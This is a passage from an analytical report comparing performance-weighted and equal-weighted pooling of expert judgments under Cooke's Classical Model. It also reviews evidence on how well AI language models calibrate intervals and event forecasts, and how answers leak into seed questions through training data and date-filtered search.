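In the Great Lakes study, the Classical Model put all the weight on the two best experts, 65% on one and 35% on the other. The performance-weighted pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for the equal-weight pool. The two pools had similar medians for the target questions, but the equal-weight intervals were 34% wider on average. Multiplying accuracy by information gives 0.24 for the performance-weighted pool, 0.12 for the best single expert and 0.01 for the equal-weight pool.

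Performance weights did better in most of the other studies too. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the performance-weighted pool had higher statistical accuracy than the equal-weight pool in 26, a higher information score in 32 and a higher product of the two in 31. (The last figure is 32 in the abstract of their 2017 paper.) These comparisons are in-sample, meaning the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test the result.

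In-sample comparisons favour performance weights because the analyst has chosen the cut-off for including experts that works best on those same questions. One possible cut-off leaves only the most accurate expert, so a pool with the same weights for every question can't have a lower combined score than that expert, and quite often the pool is that expert alone. Even when weights varied by question, one person received all the weight in 13 of the 33 studies.

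Equal weighting did better than the individual scores would suggest. Nearly three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, but the lowest score of any equal-weight pool in the 33 studies was 0.04. Overconfident experts tend to give narrow intervals in different places, so the average of their distributions is wide and usually contains the true value. But the pool may be too wide to be useful. In Hemming and colleagues' Great Barrier Reef study, the median statistical accuracy was 0.36 for the equal-weight pools and for most of the performance-weighted ones. Performance weights with an optimised cut-off raised the median information score from 1.14 to about 1.6, but in some groups they also produced point estimates worse than those of the median individual. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help but that there is "no guarantee" they will.

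This protection depends on experts making different mistakes. If they were all overconfident around the same wrong value, the average of their distributions would also be narrow and wrong.

### Clemen's objection and cross-validation

Clemen (2008) doubted that the method would beat equal weights out of sample, that is, on questions that played no part in setting the weights. Cooke (2008) called out-of-sample performance the most important issue Clemen had raised. The natural test would be to wait for the answers to the target questions, but Colson and Cooke report that researchers observed those answers in only two of the 45 older studies and none of the 33 newer ones.

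The alternative is cross-validation. The analyst sets aside some seed questions, calculates the weights from the others (the training set), and scores the pools on those set aside (the test set). *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several early attempts. Clemen and others removed one seed question at a time and tested the pool on it.

Cooke objected that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. One expert in the table gave ranges that contained five of the ten true values, and scored 0.014. If the analyst removes a question on which the true value fell below this expert's 5% quantile, the expert's score on the other nine rises to about 0.06. The expert's unnormalised weight roughly quadruples, and the analyst then tests the pool on a question that this expert got wrong. The bias is real, and it remains when the analyst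 removes two questions at a time. Later results from small test sets probably underrate performance weights slightly for the same reason.

Software errors caused further confusion. In his *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016), Cooke compared one team's scores with the published ones and found little resemblance. For a study of space debris, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was 0.000006 in one set and 0.25 in the other. He also found that another team's program chose the cut-off incorrectly. In that team's results for a study of Vesuvius, performance weights scored slightly higher than equal weights, 0.377 to 0.365. With a program that had passed checks against the standard software, equal weights scored higher, 0.380 to 0.231.

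The most complete test uses that checked program on all 49 newer studies. Cooke and colleagues train on about 80% of the seed questions in each study. With ten seed questions, this leaves two for testing, which can be chosen in 45 ways. For each split, the program calculates new weights and scores both pools on the two held-out questions. It then averages the results.

Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about two in ten million. This calculation assumes the studies are independent, but some panels came from the same project, though no expert took part in more than one study. The performance-weighted score was on average (geometric mean) 1.63 times the equal-weight score. The ratio was 2.1 in studies where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and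 1.2 in the others. It was 2.0 where one expert received all the weight and 1.4 where the weight was shared, so relying on the best expert often worked well on new questions too.

All of this advantage came from narrower distributions. Average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues regard the difference as modest, since a perfectly accurate pool should average 0.5. But with only two test questions, the score can take just five values, from 0.94 when the true values land in different middle bins to 0.007 when both land in the same outer bin. A perfectly accurate pool would then average 0.56 rather than 0.5, and a pool with correct medians and intervals wide enough to always contain the true value would average 0.65. A test this short can therefore reward intervals that are too wide, which may explain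 part of the equal-weight pool's lead. It also has too little statistical power to show whether performance weights make the pool overconfident.

The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Holding out three questions at a time gives 560 training sets, and eight experts received some weight in at least one of them. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions were held out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the weighting method in general but can't confirm the weights in any one study.

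### Judging the method by its own score

The cross-validation results use Cooke's own measure of success, the product of statistical accuracy and information. By this measure, doubling the information makes up for halving the accuracy. An analyst who mostly worries about missing an extreme outcome might disagree. Weights based on a certain score would also be expected to do well when judged by that score.

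In reply, Cooke and colleagues tested the medians. Neither of Cooke's scores rewards an expert for a median close to the true value, so the distance between the two is a reasonably independent check. They took the plain average of the experts' medians as the benchmark and compared it with the median of each pooled distribution. If $x_i$ is the true value for seed question *i*, $a_i$ the average of the experts' medians and $m_i$ the median of the pool, the comparison over *n* questions is

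$$R=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i-x_i|}{|m_i-x_i|}\right)^{1/n}$$

Dividing one error by the other removes the units, so questions about tonnes and days can go into the same average. A value above 1 means the pool's median was typically closer to the truth.

The ratio was 1.46 for equal-weight pools and 1.65 for performance-weighted pools, which means that their errors were about 32% and 39% smaller, respectively. Cooke and colleagues describe these ratios as improvements of 46% and 65%. Most of the gain came from combining whole distributions before taking the median, which requires no seed questions. Performance weights reduced the error by only about 12% relative to equal weights. The performance-weighted median was within 10% of the true value on 94 of 569 questions, and the equal-weight median on 81.

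One example shows why combining distributions helps so much. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high answers can pull an average up a long way. The medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200, so most of the benefit didn't depend on identifying the better experts.

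The medians are a fairer measure of success, but this was still an in-sample test, because Cooke and colleagues measured the errors on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights.

Rongen and colleagues instead replaced the accuracy score. Cooke's chi-square test uses only the bin each true value falls into. They used three other standard tests, which take the value's exact position in the expert's distribution and check whether the positions are spread evenly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest departure from an even spread, the Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared departures, and the Anderson–Darling test does the same but gives the tails more weight. They also included Nane and Cooke's rescaled version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The performance weights in this table all come from Cooke's usual scores, and only the measure used to judge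 the pools changes. The last two columns are averages over the 49 studies.

| Measure of accuracy | Experts above 0.05 | Performance-weighted pool | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (Cooke's) | 27% | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Anderson–Darling | 46% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 58% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 62% | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Rescaled CRPS | 32% | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Performance weights do better than equal weights on every measure except the rescaled CRPS. Rongen and colleagues found that this measure rewards experts for intervals that are too wide, and they advise against using it. Equal-weight pools may score better on it just because they are wide. The advantage of performance weights therefore doesn't depend on Cooke's test, although these comparisons are also in-sample.

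The second column matters when comparing language models with people, because the same answers can make 27% or 62% of the experts look acceptable, depending on the test. The tests that pass more experts are less sensitive to values in the tails, where overconfidence shows up. They also assume a shape for the distribution between and beyond the quantiles. The table uses the Classical Model's flat steps. With a smooth curve, the Anderson–Darling figure drops from 46% to 17%, while the chi-square figure stays the same because that test uses only the bins.

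### Whether score differences are more than chance

With only ten seed questions, an expert may score well by luck. If luck explained all the differences between experts' scores, there would be no reason to weight experts by them. Cooke and colleagues call this possibility the random expert hypothesis and test it by shuffling the answers within each panel.

For a panel of 15 experts, the program takes each seed question separately and randomly assigns its 15 answers to 15 artificial experts, one each. Each artificial expert then has a mixture of answers from different people, which removes any lasting difference in skill but leaves the answers unchanged. The program repeats this 1,000 times per study and compares the scores with those of the real panel.

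If the differences between experts are real, shuffling should lower the panel's average score, because mixing good answers with bad ones lowers the good expert's score more than it raises the bad one's. Suppose one expert catches nine of ten values and scores 0.68, and another catches three and scores 0.0001. Their average is 0.34. After shuffling, each artificial expert will catch about six and score about 0.10.

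The real panels did have higher averages. In 42 of the 49 studies, the panel's average statistical accuracy was above the median of its shuffled versions. In 20 studies it was above the 95th percentile, where chance alone would put only two or three. Cooke and colleagues calculated that the combined results from all 49 studies would have a probability of about three in a trillion under the random expert hypothesis. They estimate that the hypothesis may still be true for about one panel in five. Differences between experts were also clearer in studies with more seed questions, as one would expect if the differences were real.

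This is strong evidence that some experts consistently did better than others on the study's seed questions, but it doesn't show why. Cooke and colleagues give tiredness and distraction as examples of random influences. But an expert who was tired all afternoon would do badly on every seed question, and shuffling would break up that pattern just as it breaks up a difference in skill. Related seed questions could have the same effect, because one mistaken belief could spoil several answers. In both cases, the expert's score would be consistent within the questionnaire but might still be a poor guide to their performance on the target questions.

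Cooke and colleagues also argue that rejecting the hypothesis refutes the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights, but this doesn't follow. Even if experts differ in skill, ten questions may be too few to estimate good weights, or the experts' errors may cancel out so well that the plain average is hard to beat. The direct comparisons of the two weightings on held-out questions are better evidence. They favour performance weights, but less decisively than the shuffling test rejects chance.

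### Reputation as a substitute for testing

Seed questions take effort to write, but the usual signs of expertise are a poor way to identify good experts without them. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts rated each other. The ratings agreed with years of experience and publication records but not with performance. Weights based on scientific citations sometimes produced pools with very low statistical accuracy. On the Great Barrier Reef questions, Hemming and colleagues found that experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings didn't predict who would beat the group.

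For human panels, the case for testing experts is stronger than the case for weighting them. Specialists are usually overconfident, some much more than others, and their answers to seed questions show this when their CVs don't. Pooling different people's estimates with equal weights corrects much of the overconfidence without any scores, but it produces wide intervals. Performance weights narrow the intervals and usually improve the combined score on new questions from the same field. It is reasonable to infer from these results that they also improve the estimates of the hazard itself, but almost nobody has been able to check.

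## How well AI systems state their uncertainty

Researchers have tested language models on far more questions than a human panel answers, because asking a model a thousand questions costs little. Most of these questions come from news reports, prediction markets and quizzes, and few concern hazards. Models' intervals for quantities are usually too narrow, while their probabilities for events are often too close to 50%.

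### Intervals for quantities

In *QuantSightBench* (2026), Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numbers from news reports, with answers due between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was by how many million ounces silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025 (the answer was 117.6). Every model's training data ended before September 2025, and the models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August of that year.

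If the intervals had been correct, about 900 of the 1,000 true values would have fallen inside them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with 79.1% inside, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 came last at 61.5%. The margin of error on each figure is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the shortfall, though it may explain the order of the top few models.

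Coverage on genuine forecasts may be even lower, because some of the answers were already public. One published example question is about how much climate finance developed countries agreed to give developing countries each year by 2035. They had settled on $300 billion in November 2024.

Coverage also ignores the width of the intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore use the interval score as well, and apply it to logarithms so that the units cancel out. For a 90% interval from *l* to *u* and a true value *y*, the score is

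$$\ln\frac{u}{l}+20\,\ln\frac{l}{y}\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\}+20\,\ln\frac{y}{u}\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}$$

and lower is better. An interval from 1 to 5 scores 1.6 if it contains the true value and 8.3 if the true value is 7, whether the numbers are in metres or kilometres. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 7.0. An interval that contained the true value would have to stretch over a factor of about 1,000 to score that badly, so most of the total must come from misses, some of them large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had wide intervals that still missed almost a third of the values, which means that many of them were in the wrong place.

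Coverage was lowest for large numbers. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. When it was above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Sorting the questions by their true values exaggerates the drop somewhat. A death toll can end up in the top group because it turned out higher than anyone expected, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would miss more often there. But risk analysts' questions about deaths or economic damage often have large answers, and a model whose intervals fail at that scale would understate the worst cases.

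Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they write out before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko varied this setting for four models and gave them background text instead of a search tool. The table shows the coverage of the models' 90% intervals.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
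| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

More reasoning helped three of the four models, but only Opus 4.5 gained more than three points. Search tools helped the weaker models most, while GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had slightly lower coverage with search than with the background text at any effort setting. Prompt wording mattered about as much as effort. When the prompt didn't specify 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%.

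The item weights in the Classical Model rely on experts giving wider intervals where they know less. All the AI models did this to some degree, since their relative errors were larger on questions where their relative interval widths were larger. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Qin and Andriushchenko divide both the error and the width by the true value. An unexpectedly small true value makes both ratios large, which would produce some of the pattern by itself.

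Companies have released stronger models since the test, including GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. Newer versions in the test generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, but some gains were small. GPT-5.4's coverage was less than one point higher than GPT-5.1's.

### Neglect of the tails

An older test on small models, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), used 1,000 estimation puzzles from a school science competition, half of them for testing. A typical puzzle is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (10<sup>13</sup> for the pennies), and the models gave their intervals in powers of ten too. Their 99% intervals were too narrow, containing the answer only about 65% of the time. Some misses may be due to errors in the answer key, which consists of rough estimates.

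The confidence level in the prompt also had little effect on the models' intervals. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. The larger models in QuantSightBench widened their intervals when the prompt specified a higher level, but not by enough, and the shortfall was larger at the 95% level than at the 80% level.

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model works with only part of the distribution that its knowledge would support. Suppose that this part always contains a share β of the total probability, and that its position varies at random from one run to the next. If the model then takes the 5% and 95% quantiles of the part as though it were the whole, the interval contains 90% of β. More generally, an interval that should contain a share 1 − α contains

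$$(1-\alpha)\,\beta$$

With β = 0.65, a 90% interval would have 58.5% coverage and a 99% interval 64%. Coverage could not exceed 65% at any stated level, which fits the flat results. The proposal describes this pattern without identifying anything inside the model that produces it.

If the proposal is right, the analyst can correct for this by running the same question many times, then taking the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds. With β = 0.5, for example, the lower bounds would be spread evenly between the 2.5% and 52.5% quantiles of the full distribution. One in twenty of them would then lie below the full distribution's 5% quantile, which is the value the analyst wants.

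Epstein and colleagues prove that this remedy works under their assumptions but don't report an experiment. It fails if the runs all agree, because then there is no spread to widen the interval. At best, it recovers the distribution that the model's knowledge supports, and that distribution may be wrong.

Another approach, tested on GPT-4o-mini, works when the answer must be a single whole number. It builds an interval from the probabilities that the model computes for the leading candidates. Coverage at the 90% level was 85%, compared with 63% for the interval the model wrote out. At the 99% level, it was 90% compared with 64%. However, the interval score at the 90% level got worse. The method also requires access to the computed probabilities, which the providers of the other models in the test didn't offer in enough detail.

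### Probabilities for events

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems' forecasts of events with those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflict.

In October 2025, the best language model, GPT-4.5, still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, where lower is better (*AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*). By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear difference between the superforecasters and the leading systems (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, Cassi AI's, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries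 from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

These leading entries do more than prompt a single model. Cassi's system writes sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

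Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute has to adjust statistically because people and current models answered different questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their normal method.

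A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* argued that its comparison favours the humans. It compares a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The objection applies less to Cassi, whose system also combines several forecasts.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, along with the first quantile questions. The quantile questions would show whether the systems that forecast events well also give good intervals. In late November, Alexander was still relying on the July result.

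Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has more recent human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment had described the Metaculus professionals' lead over language models as large, which was true in 2025 but no longer is. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he considers them close. He works with a company that builds such systems.

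### The effect of market prices

For each market question, forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's price from ten days before their deadline. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens implies a chance of about 36%. A model could therefore do well by copying this price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received.

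Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying is worth. ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it into an index,

$$\text{index}=100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted Brier score}}\right)$$

so that a forecaster who always says 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25, gets about 50. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. About three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than a copier would. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the price on the day of the deadline, a harder standard because nobody had received that price in the question. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters appeared to beat it, and neither result would survive a correction for running so many tests.

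The institute also gives its own baseline models the same questions with and without the price. Their typical score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%. These baseline models have fewer tools than the leading entries, and the figures pool many runs, so the best current systems would probably do better. Still, an AI panel on a volcano or a cyber attack usually consists of general models with a prompt, and nobody trades contracts on the target questions, so there is no price to give them.

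The superforecasters saw the prices too, so this objection doesn't undermine the comparison between people and machines. But it does limit how far the success of either would carry over to questions without a market. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that AI systems add information beyond the market price. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, its system was less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone.

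Risk models also often need conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an attack succeeds if the attacker has a given AI tool. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. He also writes that both people and machines have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. One surprise at 5% proves little, but Alexander points to many similar misses. AI risk analysts therefore have particular reason to doubt a panel's calibration on AI progress, even if the same panel does well on elections and interest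 rates.

### Caution about events

A good Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration. Alur and colleagues looked at calibration directly and found that language models pull their forecasts towards 50%. When the true probability is 85%, for example, a model may forecast 60%. Even when the outcome is certain, models often forecast 95%, citing the chance of something unexpected. Alur and colleagues suspect this comes from the later stage of training, when developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers.

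AI systems are too cautious about events but overconfident about quantities, which may be partly because the tasks differ. To give a cautious event forecast, a model only has to write a number nearer the middle of a fixed scale. To give a cautious interval for a quantity, it has to generate two values far enough apart, and no fixed scale shows how far that is. The tests also used different questions and models, which may explain part of the contrast.

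For rare hazards, a bias towards 50% makes the risk look larger. If the true probability is 0.1% and an AI system gives 2%, the expected damage in the risk model is 20 times too high. This could move money away from more serious hazards, though an analyst might call it erring on the safe side.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures whether they admit to not knowing a fact. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a model can answer a factual question or decline. The company's "hallucination rate" is

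$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partly correct answers}+\text{questions declined}}$$

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It varies widely between models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate on the benchmark was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

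The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. If two models each guess wrongly on 59% of the questions they don't get right, one that gets 70 out of 100 right gives about 18 wrong answers, and one that gets 20 right gives about 47. A model that knows little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%.

In an elicitation, experts who don't know the answer give a wide interval instead of declining. The guessing rate therefore measures behavior related to calibration, but not calibration itself. It counts a wrong answer the same whether the model would have given it a 30% or a 95% chance of being right. Nobody has shown that models with low guessing rates give better intervals. An analyst could easily test this by asking the same models for quantiles.

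### Setting models beside human experts

Most human experts in the Classical Model database were also overconfident, and only 27% had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. The same figure can't be calculated for models from the published QuantSightBench results, because Qin and Andriushchenko don't report which bins the true values fell into. The models' answers contain nearly everything else Cooke's formula needs, since the prompts asked for a median as well as an interval.

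A model's coverage gives a rough estimate of how often its statistical accuracy score would be above 0.05, assuming that its misses fall equally often above and below its intervals, that half the true values lie above its medians, and that the questions are independent. On ten seeds, a model with 79% coverage would score above 0.05 about 86% of the time, and a model with 61.5% coverage about half the time. Even the worst model in QuantSightBench would therefore score above 0.05 more often than the typical human expert, if its performance carried over to the seeds of a real study.

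That condition is doubtful. Only 7% of the QuantSightBench questions are about science, health or the environment, and many of the others concern business, politics or sport. The human experts answered technical questions from their own fields, which may well be harder. The models could search the news before answering, while specialists in an elicitation generally rely on what they already know. Human scores are also lowered by related seed questions and by medians that are consistently too high or too low, and the conversion assumes that neither problem affects the models.

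The event comparisons have a different weakness, which is that they measure models against superforecasters, who are good at forecasting in general but may not know much about the subject. A model that matches them on elections, share prices and sport may still do worse than a volcanologist on questions about volcanoes. To compare models fairly with specialists, an analyst would have to give both the same seed questions and the same access to sources, and make sure that neither had seen the answers, which is harder with a model.

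### Widening intervals with past misses

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, the analyst can widen them. Epstein and colleagues use conformal adjustment, which sets the amount from past errors. For each past question *i* with interval $L_i$ to $U_i$ and true value $y_i$, the analyst calculates

$$s_i=\max\{L_i-y_i,\;y_i-U_i\}$$

This is the distance by which the true value fell outside the interval, and it is negative if the value fell inside. The analyst sorts the *n* distances from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

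$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Every new interval then gets this distance added at both ends.

Suppose a model gave 90% intervals for the peak water level in nine past floods. The true level was inside the interval in six of them and outside by 5, 20 and 40 cm in the other three. For 90% coverage, *k* is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the analyst takes the largest distance, 40 cm, and a new interval from 300 to 400 cm becomes 260 to 440 cm. For 80% coverage, *k* is 8, so the distance is 20 cm and the interval becomes 280 to 420 cm. If all nine levels had fallen well inside their intervals, the distance would be negative and the new interval would shrink.

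Seed questions in different units need a common scale, and logarithms provide one when all the values are positive. The analyst then widens a range by multiplying its upper end and dividing its lower end by the same factor, instead of adding a fixed amount to the upper end and subtracting it from the lower.

The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α on average, however bad the original intervals were. Epstein and colleagues calibrated it on 500 puzzles, and coverage on the other 500 was close to the stated level for all the models they adjusted. The interval score improved by about a quarter at the 90% level and by more than half at the 99% level, so the gain in coverage outweighed the penalty for wider intervals.

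The method is much cruder with the number of seed questions in a typical human study. Ten are barely enough for 90% intervals, and the worst miss alone determines how much the intervals widen. There is about an 11% chance that the ten questions drawn will produce adjusted intervals that contain the true value less than 80% of the time in the long run. For 99% intervals, the analyst needs at least 99 seed questions.

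The guarantee also assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the one with the unknown answer. A forecast of next month's flood may meet this assumption if the old questions were about floods on the same river. The assumption fails if the old questions were about last year's earthquake counts and the new one is about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Because every interval gets the same adjustment, intervals may also end up too wide for easy questions and still too narrow for hard ones.

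Event probabilities need a different correction. Alur and colleagues use Platt scaling, which in its usual form changes a probability *p* into *p′* by

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

The analyst chooses *a* and *b* to fit past outcomes. If *a* is above 1, probabilities move away from 50%, which counteracts the caution. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, but a forecast of 1% becomes 0.01%, which makes a rare hazard look a hundred times rarer. An analyst who has fitted the formula to elections and interest rates has no good reason to trust it for probabilities this low.

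### Whose answer it is after a correction

If an analyst doubles the width of a volcanologist's interval, the result is no longer what the volcanologist believes. The volcanologist can object, and may have good reasons for being more certain about this question than about the seed questions. A volcanologist who knows about the correction in advance can also narrow the interval to cancel it out. These are reasons for human panels to leave experts' answers unchanged and account for overconfidence in the weights.

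With a language model, it is less clear which answer counts as its own. GPT-4o-mini's written 90% intervals contained 63% of the answers, while the intervals from its computed probabilities contained 85%. A different prompt or reasoning setting would give another interval. Since Cooke's definition of an expert includes computer code, the analyst can define the expert as the whole procedure, including the model, the prompt, the number of runs and any correction. ForecastBench already does this by scoring Cassi's system as one forecaster.

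The analyst should therefore score the version of the answers that will go into the risk model. If the analyst will correct the target answers, the seed answers need the same correction, or the weights will reflect the uncorrected system's performance. But the analyst must not use the same seeds to fit the correction and to score it. With ten seeds and a 90% level, conformal adjustment widens the intervals until they contain all ten true values. Any model whose medians are too high on five questions and too low on the other five would then have a statistical accuracy of 0.55, however overconfident it was before the adjustment. The weights would depend entirely on the information scores, which Cooke intended to have only a minor effect.

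A sound procedure uses one set of questions to set the correction and another to compute the scores. This would be hard to do with a human panel, where ten or twenty seeds already take up much of the experts' time. A model can answer several hundred, so the limit is how many suitable questions the analyst can find. Also publishing the uncorrected scores would show how much of a model's accuracy depends on the correction. This matters most when the target questions are unlike the seeds. A human expert or a model may widen its interval for an unfamiliar question, but a fixed correction treats that question like all the others.

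## Choosing seed questions for AI systems

A seed question works only if the expert doesn't know the answer. If the answer was in a language model's training data, or the model finds it with a search tool, the model's score partly reflects access to the answer. That access won't help on a target question, because nobody has written down the target question's answer.

### How answers leak

Training data are the most obvious source of leakage. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether Kodak's share price rose or fell on 29 July 2020. The prompt gave the company's name and ticker and the date, but no news. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Kodak had announced a large government loan the day before, the price roughly quadrupled, and newspapers covered the story for months.

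Seed answers from published elicitations can also leak into training data. Anduryl, an open-source program for the Classical Model, comes with the seed answers and the experts' estimates from dozens of past studies. An analyst may want to reuse these seeds because human scores already exist for them, but developers may have trained their models on the same files.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang drew both the seed and target questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two public collections of multiple-choice exam questions. If the models have memorized some of the answers, this helps them equally on seeds and targets. The weights could then work well in this test but fail on a hazard nobody has measured.

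Leakage can also lower a score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models' recall of 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi. The models remembered entertainment events best and often misremembered those involving weather, climate and politics. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) finds that confident false memories pull forecasts further from market prices than missing memories do. On a seed question about a quantity, a false memory would probably produce a narrow interval in the wrong place.

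Sometimes an AI system can infer the answer to a question from the fact that the answer is already known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine an analyst in 2025 who uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is known in 2025, it must be "no". They found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of one published set of forecasting questions and at least 10% of another. Analysts can avoid it by using only questions that would be resolved by the scoring date whatever the answer.

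### Telling a model to forget

The easiest defence is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on nine models, using more than 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff (the date its training data end), and the others after.

The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the newer questions were barely harder. Instructing the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 narrowed the gap between their two scores by 48%.

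Questions from the last quarter of 2024 provide the best evidence that the gap came from memory. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered most of that period, and the model scored 0.136. GPT-5.1's data ended in September 2024, and it scored 0.204 on the same questions. The two models scored about the same on questions that were new to both.

Checking the model's written reasoning is not enough to detect leakage. About 98% of the reasoning Li and colleagues checked did not refer to later events, but the models still had their advantage. The remaining gap was larger for models trained to reason at length (0.086) than for the others (0.064).

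### Questions from after the training cutoff

It is safer to use questions whose answers became known after the model's training ended, but the stated cutoff is not a reliable guide to when that was. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it for the date Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year, it replied that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, though it may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. They recommend adding a buffer of a few months or, better, using the model's release date, because training data can't come from after the release.

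The release date doesn't help if the model can search the web. Analysts often restrict the search to pages from before a given date, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that date filters work badly. The study used Google and DuckDuckGo to collect about 100 pages for each of some 390 resolved questions.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
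|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the date limit | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page containing a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some sites had updated a page without changing its date. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a date cutoff in 2021, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. An old article can also have a sidebar with new headlines.

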